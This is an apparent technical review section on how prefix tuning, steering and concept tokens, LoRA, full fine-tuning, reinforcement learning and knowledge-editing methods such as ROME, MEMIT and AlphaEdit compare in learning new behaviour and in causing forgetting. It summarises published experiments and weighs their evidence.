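Petrov, Torr and Bibi concluded in 2023 that a prefix can only bias the output of attention and can't change which words in the request the model attends to. For example, if a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half of that attention leaves the words with 30% and 20%, still in the ratio 3 to 2.

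Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept this for shallow models but dispute that it explains poor results in deep ones. The prefix changes the first layer's output. The second layer computes its queries and keys from that output, so later layers can redistribute attention among the real words. They tested prefix tuning, a relative of soft prompting that adds trained vectors at every layer, on two models of three and seven billion parameters. In both, the final layer's attention among the real words changed visibly.

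Those attention maps are weak evidence because they come from one example per dataset. A broader test compared layer 18 activations in Qwen2.5 3B after tuning with those of the original model, using a similarity score of at most 1. The score was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.80 with 64 and 0.998 with LoRA. The prefix therefore does more than the simple account suggests, and it changes the activations far more than LoRA does. Yet on a date-understanding task, the model reached only 52% accuracy with prefix tuning, compared with 61% with LoRA.

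Wang and colleagues blame the share α instead, because a long prefix takes too much attention away from the request, while a long request leaves the prefix with little influence. Their method adds the trained contribution outside the weighted average and reached 77% on the same task. But it also replaces the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of α. The prefixes may also have been undertrained, since the paper reports a training step size of 0.00002, while Genewein and colleagues used 0.005 for their soft prompts.

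### Steering tokens and written instructions

Two studies from 2026 partly fill the gap that SteerScope left at the input embeddings, by comparing single trained vectors with written instructions.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for each of 15 checkable behaviours, such as answering in French or using 50 to 70 words. They ran the same frozen model with the written instruction and with the vector in its place, and adjusted the vector to reduce the KL divergence between the two outputs. For single behaviours, the vectors were about as strong as the instructions, as one would expect from vectors trained to imitate them. On Qwen3-8B, compliance was 92.0% with the vectors and 91.7% with the instructions.

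To combine behaviours, they trained another vector that goes between the others and acts as a learned "and". The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement. "New" means that the joining vector was trained without at least one of the behaviours. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst orderings of three requirements.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new | Order gap |
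|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Steering tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 25.5 |
| Tokens without the joining vector | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 55.8 |
| Tokens and instructions together | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 15.2 |
| Merged LoRAs | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 | – |

Words combine fairly well without special training, but the learned vectors needed the joining vector to do so. The vectors also didn't consistently outperform instructions. On new combinations of three requirements, they did better on four of seven models, though by only 0.1 points on one of them, and worse on the other three. With four requirements on Qwen3-14B, tokens alone fell to 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions.

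Using learned embeddings together with written instructions was more reliable. On new combinations of three requirements, this beat instructions alone in all seven models, by 2 to 13 points, and with four requirements it reached 67.5%. Operators who can supply embeddings therefore have little reason to drop the written instruction. The steering experiments also supported keeping the prompt.

The study provides less evidence about side effects. A judge model rated answer quality at 4.9 out of 5 for tokens, instructions and the combination, but it scored only answers that had met all the requirements. Radevski and colleagues did not test knowledge, mathematics or refusals. The vectors also benefited from 50,000 training examples per behaviour, while the instructions needed none.

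### Learning a concept from its definition

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained embeddings without any examples of the behaviour. They collected definitions of a concept, replaced its name with a new token, and trained only that token's embedding to help Llama 3.1 8B predict the definitions.

One concept was recasting, in which a teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. The model had to recast faulty answers and then ask a follow-up question. Sastre and Rosá graded its replies to 306 answers based on schoolchildren's writing, 91 of which contained no mistake.

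| System prompt | Recast a faulty answer | "Corrected" a faultless answer | Asked a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request to correct | 23.3% | 7.7% | not measured |
| The word "recasting" | 16.7% | 70.3% | not measured |
| Concept token | 62.3% | 53.8% | 98.0% |
| Eight paragraphs of definitions | 94.0% | 90.1% | 63.1% |

The learned token was weaker than the full definitions but had smaller side effects. It was stronger than the bare word and less prone to needless correction. But neither the definitions nor the bare word was a good prompt. Sastre and Rosá did not try a short instruction that explained how to recast and told the model to leave correct answers alone, and SteerScope showed that a carefully written prompt can work much better than a crude one.

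For a second concept, hallucination, the concept token had no advantage over the plain word. The model answered 1,000 factual questions without looking anything up. Telling it not to generate the concept token cut false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, but also cut correct ones from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Using the plain word "hallucinations" instead cut false answers to 19.1% and correct ones to 15.5%. Sastre and Rosá did not test combinations of concept tokens.

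They also trained a token on a 35-page article about an invented tower in Montevideo. The model then treated the token as a famous tower in that city, but often made up its height and dates. A vector can make a model recite more than a thousand tokens in order, yet this one did not reliably supply single facts when asked. Reciting only requires each token to lead to the next, while answering a question requires finding one detail from a new starting point, which the training on definitions did not include.

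## Do adapters disturb a model less than full fine-tuning?

Learned input vectors leave a model's weights alone. A LoRA adapter changes them, but in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can. In SteerScope, where models only had to bring up a topic, LoRA was nearly as strong as full fine-tuning on the smaller model and lost less relevance. Most fine-tuning research concerns harder tasks, such as teaching a model to program, and the side effect it measures is *forgetting*, a decline in abilities the original model had.

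### What low rank restricts

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. A rank-16 LoRA adds the product BA, where B has 16 columns of 4,096 numbers and A has 16 rows of 4,096. Training therefore sets

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

numbers, or 0.78% of the full count. At rank 256 the count is about 2.1 million, or 12.5%.

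For an input x, the adapter computes Ax, which is only 16 numbers, and uses them to combine the 16 columns of B. It therefore responds to at most 16 directions of the input. The matrix's output doesn't change for any input perpendicular to all 16, and such inputs fill a space of 4,080 dimensions. If the rows of A pointed in random directions, they would capture on average 0.4% of the squared length of an unrelated input. Training doesn't choose directions at random, but the small number of directions is the basic reason to expect less spillover from a LoRA than from full fine-tuning.

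However, an update's rank does not limit its size. Training can make a rank-one update large enough to badly disturb every input with a component in the single input direction it acts on.

### Code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in detail on two demanding tasks, programming and mathematics. They trained Llama 2 7B either by continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, or by instruction tuning, on roughly 73 to 103 million tokens of questions with answers. They tested programming on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and mathematics on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three tests of common sense and elementary science.

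| Training | Best new score, LoRA rank 256 | Best new score, full | Old abilities, LoRA rank 256 | Old abilities, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Raw mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Code questions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics questions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

The scores for old abilities don't always come from the same point in training as the best new scores. Even so, the table supports the paper's title only in part. At rank 256, adapters learned almost as much as full fine-tuning from mathematics questions and just as much from code questions, but much less from both kinds of raw text. The amount of forgetting differed a lot between the two methods for code, but hardly at all for mathematics.

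Lower ranks learned less, especially in programming. After four passes through the code questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. On mathematics questions, rank 64 scored 62.4%, already close to full fine-tuning.

A model that learns less usually forgets less, so the trade-off curves are more informative than the averages. On code questions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On raw code, full fine-tuning forgot more at every score both methods reached. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had the slightly better curve. On raw mathematics, the curves overlapped at first, then full fine-tuning reached higher scores without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues note that their mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences, so this training may have changed the model's existing behavior less.

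They also measured the rank of the weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code. Capturing 90% of the variance in those changes took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. This may explain why LoRA fell behind, but it doesn't prove that the task needs a high rank. They point out that low-rank solutions could exist that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models with equal scores can still have quite different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared them with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

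W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. After full fine-tuning, the strongest parts of a matrix closely resembled those of the original, but after LoRA training some of the strongest parts resembled none of the original ones. The paper calls these *intruder dimensions* and defines them as singular vectors whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Such vectors can exist in high dimensions even though the original vectors span the whole space. For example, the sum of 4,096 perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them.

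Intruder dimensions appeared in Llama 2 7B at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 LoRA trained on mathematics had none, and fully fine-tuned models almost never had them among their ten strongest parts.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, but LoRA forgot less, as measured by how well the model predicted text similar to its original training data. So LoRA's advantage there didn't come simply from learning less.

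Whether LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning depended on the settings. On one of the six tasks, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was varied for a rank-8 LoRA. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than the fully fine-tuned baseline. Across these runs, which used one small model, the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker in Llama 2 7B, at 0.59.

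To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

new W = W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder, so λ = 1 leaves it unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. For a rank-256 LoRA trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an original part of similar strength made forgetting worse.

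That last comparison shows less than it seems to, because the original model relied on its own parts and never had the intruders. Weakening an intruder partly undoes the training, so we would expect some recovery. Surprisingly, the new skill survived almost intact, which means the intruders were much stronger than the task required.

Intruder dimensions also accumulate across tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Keeping a separate adapter for each task and loading only the one in use avoids this accumulation.

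### Protecting the weights that matter

A penalty on changes to important weights can reduce LoRA's forgetting further. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add to the training loss the term

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is one of the adapter's parameters, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the model's old abilities are to changes in θᵢ, using squared gradients on a small data sample. A shift of 0.1 adds 1 unit to the penalty if Fᵢ is 100 but only 0.01 if Fᵢ is 1, so training makes most of its changes where they do little harm to those abilities.

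After ordinary rank-16 LoRA training on school mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 60.9% on three older tests and scored 24.8% on the new one. Adding a penalty based on sensitivity estimates changed these scores to 64.9% and 24.0% at a strong setting, and to 63.5% and 25.3% at a weaker one. At the weaker setting, a plain penalty that treated every parameter alike gave 63.3% and 24.8%, so the sensitivity estimates added almost nothing. They helped more at the strong setting, where the plain penalty kept the older average at 65.7% but cut the new score to 18.4%. The sample data came from the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which makes the task easier than protecting unknown abilities.

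### The same weights, trained differently

The training method can matter as much as the number of weights trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate finished answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B with reinforcement learning and with supervised training on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They ran dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. For the same gains in the new skill, reinforcement learning barely changed scores on six older benchmarks, while supervised training lowered them substantially, most of all when the new skill was mathematics.

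*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model.

| Trained on | New task, supervised | Other tasks, supervised | New task, reinforcement | Other tasks, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
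| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Both teams tried to find which difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method that learned only from the model's own correct answers and another that also learned from wrong answers, but used answers written by others. Only the first forgot as little as full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The reduced forgetting seems to come from *on-policy* data, meaning answers that the model itself writes during training.

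### A law of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under both kinds of training. They proposed KL(P₀‖P₁), the KL divergence between the original and the changed model, averaged over prompts from the new task. An engineer can measure this without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

The test of this idea used a toy task that allowed many complete training runs. A small network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained further only to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even label counted as correct for any even digit. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

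A quadratic curve in the KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and the same curve fitted both kinds of training. The KL divergence in the other direction gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change reached at most 0.58, and measures of activation change at most 0.55. The rank of the update could not predict forgetting, because every algorithm produced full-rank updates. In the language models, the KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71.

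If this law holds in general, an adapter protects old abilities only to the extent that it keeps the model's outputs on the new task close to the original ones.

### The oracle experiment

The law also suggests that supervised training should be harmless with the right labels, and the toy task is simple enough to calculate them. Suppose that the original network, shown a 4, gives 30% to the label 4, 10% to the label 8 and 60% to odd digits. The retrained network must put everything on even labels, and it can do so in many ways:

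| New labels | KL(P₁‖P₀) |
|---|---|
| Always 8 | log(1/0.1) = 2.30 |
| Always 4 | log(1/0.3) = 1.20 |
| 4 in 75% of cases, 8 in 25% | log(1/0.4) = 0.92 |

All three solutions are fully accurate. The last is closest to the original network because it keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the two even labels. Reinforcement learning tends towards this solution because it samples labels from the network itself and strengthens the correct ones in proportion to how often they occur. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, it reaches the closest solution. Ordinary supervised training learns whichever solution its training labels specify.

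The network forgot even less when trained by supervised learning on the closest labels (the "oracle") than when trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned rather than on the training algorithm.

The oracle can't be reproduced exactly for a language model, because nobody can list every correct answer to a chemistry question. Chen and colleagues approximated it with supervised training on answers that a model had written during a reinforcement learning run. The resulting model learned slightly less than one trained with reinforcement learning and forgot slightly more.

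In another of their experiments, the original model answered each question five times and was then trained on its correct answers. By the argument above, these answers come from the closest possible distribution, yet the models forgot severely. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge. Its KL divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning, so it had moved much further than its training answers required. It may have memorised the particular answers instead of learning their distribution. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, so staying close to the original depends on how training proceeds as well as on the initial answers.

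### How well does the law hold?

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their own runs and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting (R² = 0.27). Reinforcement learning had lower divergence and lower loss than supervised training, as the law predicts. But ranking the two kinds of supervised training by divergence did not match ranking them by loss. When Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on general knowledge, using its own answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while using a larger model's answers gave a higher divergence of 9.2 but a smaller loss of 11.9 points.

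This correlation pools different tasks and models, so it may understate how well the law holds. On arithmetic puzzles, reinforcement learning produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama 3.2 1B with no loss. The scale of the divergence evidently varies between tasks, so it is more useful for comparing runs on one task than for predicting a loss in points.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) challenge the link between divergence and forgetting more strongly. They trained models on two sets of documents, invented news that contradicts what the models had learned and biomedical texts. For the news, the correlations between divergence and forgetting were between 0.22 and 0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative, at −0.40 to −0.55, so in those three cases the runs that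 diverged more tended to forget less.

Each of these correlations is based on six runs, and none exceeds about 0.81 in size, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with six points. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, which makes any pattern harder to detect. These results are a reason to doubt that the law holds universally, but they can't show that it is false.

### Circuits and conflicting tokens

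Even where the KL law holds, it describes a correlation without explaining it. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism in attention heads. They searched Qwen2.5 3B for a *circuit*, a set of heads sufficient for answering chemistry questions, and repeated the search after each kind of training. The original circuit had 297 heads, about half the model's total. The circuit after supervised training contained 52% of those heads, and the one after reinforcement learning contained 68%.

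Chance alone would produce much of this overlap. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 of the model's 576 heads, so a random choice of that many would include 46% of the original ones on average. For reinforcement learning, the chance figure is 51%. Accounting for chance makes the contrast between the two methods more striking, but it also raises the question of how much two searches on the same unchanged model would agree. And since the circuit is the one for chemistry, its survival is little direct evidence about common sense or programming, where forgetting occurs.

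In the same experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less despite a larger KL divergence. This is not a clear counterexample to the law, because the law concerns divergence on the new task and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the original.

Another explanation is that particular tokens in the training text cause the damage. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The slope of this loss is p − 1 with respect to the correct token's score, and equals a token's own probability with respect to any other token's score. Suppose the model gives the correct token 1% and a rival 95%. Training then pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 0.99 and the rival's down with a strength of 0.95. If the probability were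 spread evenly over 100 tokens, the correct token would get the same push, but each of the others would be pushed down with a strength of only 0.01. In the first case, called a *confident conflict*, training overrides a strong prediction and is more likely to disturb whatever else depends on that prediction.

If so, giving conflicting tokens less weight in training should help. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried TALR, which reduces the weight of all improbable tokens, whether or not the model is confident in a different token. Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.9% on hard mathematics before training on biomedical texts. After training, it scored 47.0% with TALR and 35.1% without it, and it learned the biomedical material equally well either way. On the invented news, TALR raised the mathematics score only from 24.5% to 26.5%, and the model learned fewer of the new facts. The conflicts in the news are the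 facts the model is supposed to learn, which may be why giving them less weight works poorly there.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that the training data can cause forgetting even without interference inside the model. It treats a model's behaviour as a mixture of old behaviour, with share β, and new behaviour, with share 1 − β. If the two don't overlap and the model already produces the new behaviour perfectly, the loss from supervised training on new examples alone is log(1/(1 − β)). This loss falls from 0.69 when β is one half to 0.11 when β is a tenth and zero when no old behaviour remains, so training keeps reducing β. If a tenth of the training examples show the old behaviour, the loss is lowest when β is also a tenth.

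Their model of reinforcement learning doesn't show this collapse, but it assumes that the target includes the old behaviour. Real models also receive prompts that indicate which behaviour is appropriate, so a new skill needn't displace an old one.

### Rank, learning rate or training data?

The experiments on invented news allow a direct comparison. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain in correct answers about the news. The second is the average change on three older skills (following instructions, mathematics and programming), calculated from the scores Padmanabhan and colleagues report. Both are in percentage points.

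| Model | Full, rate chosen for learning | Full, rate chosen to limit losses | LoRA, rank 16 | Full, DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +25.4, −16.5 | +20.8, −1.8 | +20.1, −3.7 | +28.7, −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.0, −10.6 | +13.8, −1.2 | +10.9, −3.0 | +24.8, −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +18.2, −12.2 | +12.1, −1.2 | +18.6, −2.2 | +15.9, −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +19.1, −9.2 | +16.3, −1.1 | +13.6, +2.0 | +21.1, −2.0 |

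LoRA seems to prevent most of the damage (first column versus third), but so does full fine-tuning with a different learning rate. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning at the rate chosen to limit losses learned more and forgot less than LoRA. On the other two models, each method was better on one of the two measures.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to LoRA. Padmanabhan and colleagues picked the second column's learning rate using the same skill tests that the table reports, but they didn't tune LoRA's rate separately and ran it at the rate that suited learning in general. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. At a higher rate, LoRA might have learned more here, though the RoBERTa results suggest it might also have forgotten more. LoRA also didn't always do better. After training on the biomedical texts,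 the Qwen2.5 7B LoRA scored 48.8% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 54.1% after ordinary full fine-tuning.

Rank mainly limits how much a model can learn from difficult or unfamiliar material. Raising it from 16 to 256 added 14 points on code questions in Llama 2 7B. But Biderman and colleagues found that even low ranks matched full fine-tuning on a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks. The effect of rank on forgetting also depends on how the engineer scales the adapter. Most software multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that keeping α at 8 for all ranks gave the same accuracy on the new task as raising α with the rank, but caused more intruder dimensions and more forgetting.

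The learning rate has a larger effect, but lowering it reduced new knowledge by 1 to 6 points in the table. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training at a low learning rate caused less forgetting but didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

Changing what the model learns from can improve both sides of the trade-off. The last column shows DiSC, proposed by Padmanabhan and colleagues, which splits each document at several points. The original model reads everything before a split and predicts the next sentence, and the model in training is trained to match those probabilities without seeing the earlier text. The targets are therefore the original model's own predictions, which is consistent with the evidence for on-policy data. DiSC changes all the weights, yet on Qwen2.5 7B it lost no more of the older skills than LoRA did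 and gained 8.6 points more on the news.

The training data also affects which abilities suffer. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that developers had added after pretraining, such as following instructions. Across seven tests, the correlation between how much a skill had gained from that added training and how much it lost in fine-tuning was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on plain documents seems to move an assistant back towards being a text predictor, and training a LoRA on the same documents has the same effect.

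## Why do small edits to stored facts damage unrelated abilities?

The changes from model editing add up, even though it looks safer than ordinary fine-tuning because each edit targets a single fact. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), 100 edits with ROME, a widely used editing method, reduced an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 53.5% to zero.

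### Facts as keys and values

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats an MLP's down-projection matrix W as a store of facts. The matrix's input at a given token is the *key* k, and its output Wk is the *value*. If the key for "France" produces a value that later layers can decode as "Paris", the matrix in this sense stores the capital of France.

ROME uses *causal tracing* to find a suitable layer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes this as a procedure that corrupts the input until the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the model's internal states one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. ROME then takes the key k* at the last token of the subject and uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer.

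The edited matrix W′ must satisfy W′k* = v*. Many matrices do, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for ordinary text. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys from such text. A change ΔW then shifts the outputs by an average squared amount equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ΔW C ΔWᵀ. Minimising this trace subject to ΔWk* = v* − Wk* gives

ΔW C = λk*ᵀ, and so ΔW = λk*ᵀC⁻¹,

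where λ is a column of unknown numbers. Multiplying both sides by k* and applying the constraint gives λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The edit is therefore

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The edit changes the output for any key k by the correction v* − Wk* multiplied by u·k, which equals 1 when k = k*.

### What one edit does to other keys

Suppose keys have only two coordinates, k* = (1, 0), and C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The two coordinates are then equally large on average and tend to have the same sign. C⁻¹k* = (4/3, −2/3) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 4/3, so u = (1, −0.5).

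The key (0.5, 1) gives u·k = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the edit doesn't change its output. The key (0, 1) gives −0.5, so its output moves by half the correction in the opposite direction, even though this key is perpendicular to k*. ROME uses this u because keys like (0.5, 1) are more typical of the text used to compute C than keys like (0, 1). Using k* as u would leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged but move the output for (0.5, 1) by half the correction. In this example, using C lowers the average squared disturbance over ordinary text from 1 to 0.75, in units of the squared correction, but can't remove it.

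C also can't separate two questions that share a key. Guo and colleagues point out that in a standard language model, the key for a subject can't depend on the words that come after it. The key at "France" is therefore identical in "France has its capital in" and "France has as its president", so an edit to the capital shifts the value for both questions by the full correction. The model can still read the president's name from the shifted value only if v* is chosen to preserve it.

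The same property limits what an edit can achieve. A question that gives the new capital and asks for the country has a different subject and therefore a different key, so the edit may not affect the answer. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, mix the relation into the key. For these models, Guo and colleagues fitted each edit to several partly hidden versions of the statement, in both directions. This raised correct answers to reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% on the model LLaDA-8B, whereas editing methods designed for standard models raised them by less than three points.

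### Spreading and projecting edits

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, give the standard solution, where the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values and K₀ holds keys to preserve:

ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

ROME fits the new value exactly while minimising the disturbance. This formula instead balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to C, it would make only 4/7 of the desired correction at k*. In practice, editing methods collect far more preserved keys and adjust the weight given to them.

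MEMIT also spreads the correction across several layers, so more matrices change but none has to change much. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the correction, and the next three make a quarter, a third and a half of what remains at each step. The last layer makes up the rest. Each layer therefore supplies 20% of the total if nothing in between alters these contributions.

AlphaEdit adds a projection P that removes every part of the update that would act on preserved keys. Since PK₀ = 0,

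(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the outputs for those keys stay exactly the same. To protect the key (0, 1) in the example, P deletes the second coordinate, which turns u into (1, 0). The key (0, 1) no longer moves, but (0.5, 1) now moves by half the correction. AlphaEdit thus protects the keys in its sample and any combinations of them, and other keys may still move. The sample can't be too complete either, because if its keys filled the whole space, P would delete every edit. In practice the method treats directions that ordinary text barely uses as free.

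Small effects on unrelated outputs matter more as edits accumulate. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output by 1% of the output's original size. If the shifts point in random directions, 1,000 edits move the output by about 32% (1% times the square root of 1,000). If they all point the same way, they move it by ten times its original size.

### From one edit to hundreds

Ren and colleagues tested nine methods that change or add weights, and two that keep new facts outside the model, on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each method on four measures. Reliability is the share of edited questions that get the new answer, and generalization is that share for paraphrases of those questions. Locality again concerns unrelated questions. Portability covers questions that require the model to use the new fact, for example by reasoning from it or reversing it.

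Many earlier tests supplied the correct start of the answer and checked only the next token. Ren and colleagues had the models write complete answers, which another language model compared with the reference answers. This judge agreed with people in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table shows reliability, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B after increasing numbers of edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. MEND trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

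| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decline is often sudden. A model edited with MEMIT still recalled 71% of the edited facts after 500 edits but none after 1,000, so a test at 500 would have given little warning.

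AlphaEdit also preserved general abilities much better than the other methods. On the reasoning model, average mathematics accuracy was 53.5% before editing, 53.9% after 10 AlphaEdit edits and 53.1% after 100. The average of three broader tests fell from 54.2% to 52.9%. Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages core capabilities, but these figures don't support that claim for AlphaEdit, at least up to 100 edits.

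AlphaEdit had larger side effects on other facts. Llama 3.1's locality score fell from 14.3% to 8.4% after edits from the whole ZsRE dataset. (This score evidently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, since the original model would otherwise score 100%.) A separate check compared answers token by token with the original model's. Only 38% of tokens matched after a single AlphaEdit edit, and 11% after sequential edits. This check is strict, since one different word early in an answer can change everything after it, but it shows that a model can keep its mathematical ability while answering many unrelated questions differently.

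Raising AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates made single edits to Llama 3 less likely to work, but made edits more likely to survive a sequence. With a low penalty, the model gave the new answer 86.6% of the time after single edits but only 37.2% after the full sequence. With a penalty ten times as large, the figures were 65.0% and 66.7%. Llama 2 and Mistral rarely or never gave the new answer after sequential edits with either penalty, so the method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

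### Putting the fact in the prompt

One of the two methods that do not change the weights is SCR, a simple retrieval system. It stores new facts as text, looks up the ones that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so it acts through the input. The table compares SCR with AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B after each was given the whole ZsRE dataset, with all scores in percent.

| | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
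|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 35.5 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 55.6 |

SCR's biggest advantage is in portability. A model can combine a sentence in its prompt with other things it knows, while an edited matrix supplies a new value only when the right key appears.

SCR had the best average for every model and dataset in the main comparisons, but it didn't have the best score on every measure. On Qwen3-14B, ROME gave the new answer 68.5% of the time after single edits, compared with 49.3% for SCR. SCR also changed many unrelated answers. After sequential edits, only 47% of tokens in those answers matched the original model's, perhaps because SCR sometimes retrieved irrelevant facts. GRACE, the other method that keeps the weights fixed, matched 100% because it replaces an activation only when the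 input closely resembles a stored edit. For the same reason, it handled only 2.7% of paraphrases on Llama 3.1.

Some of the comparisons give SCR an advantage. In a test on news-like events, SCR received the original text, while the weight-editing methods received short facts that another model had split it into. SCR averaged 52.0% on Llama 3.1 in this test, against 17.1% for AlphaEdit, and detail lost in the splitting may account for part of this gap.

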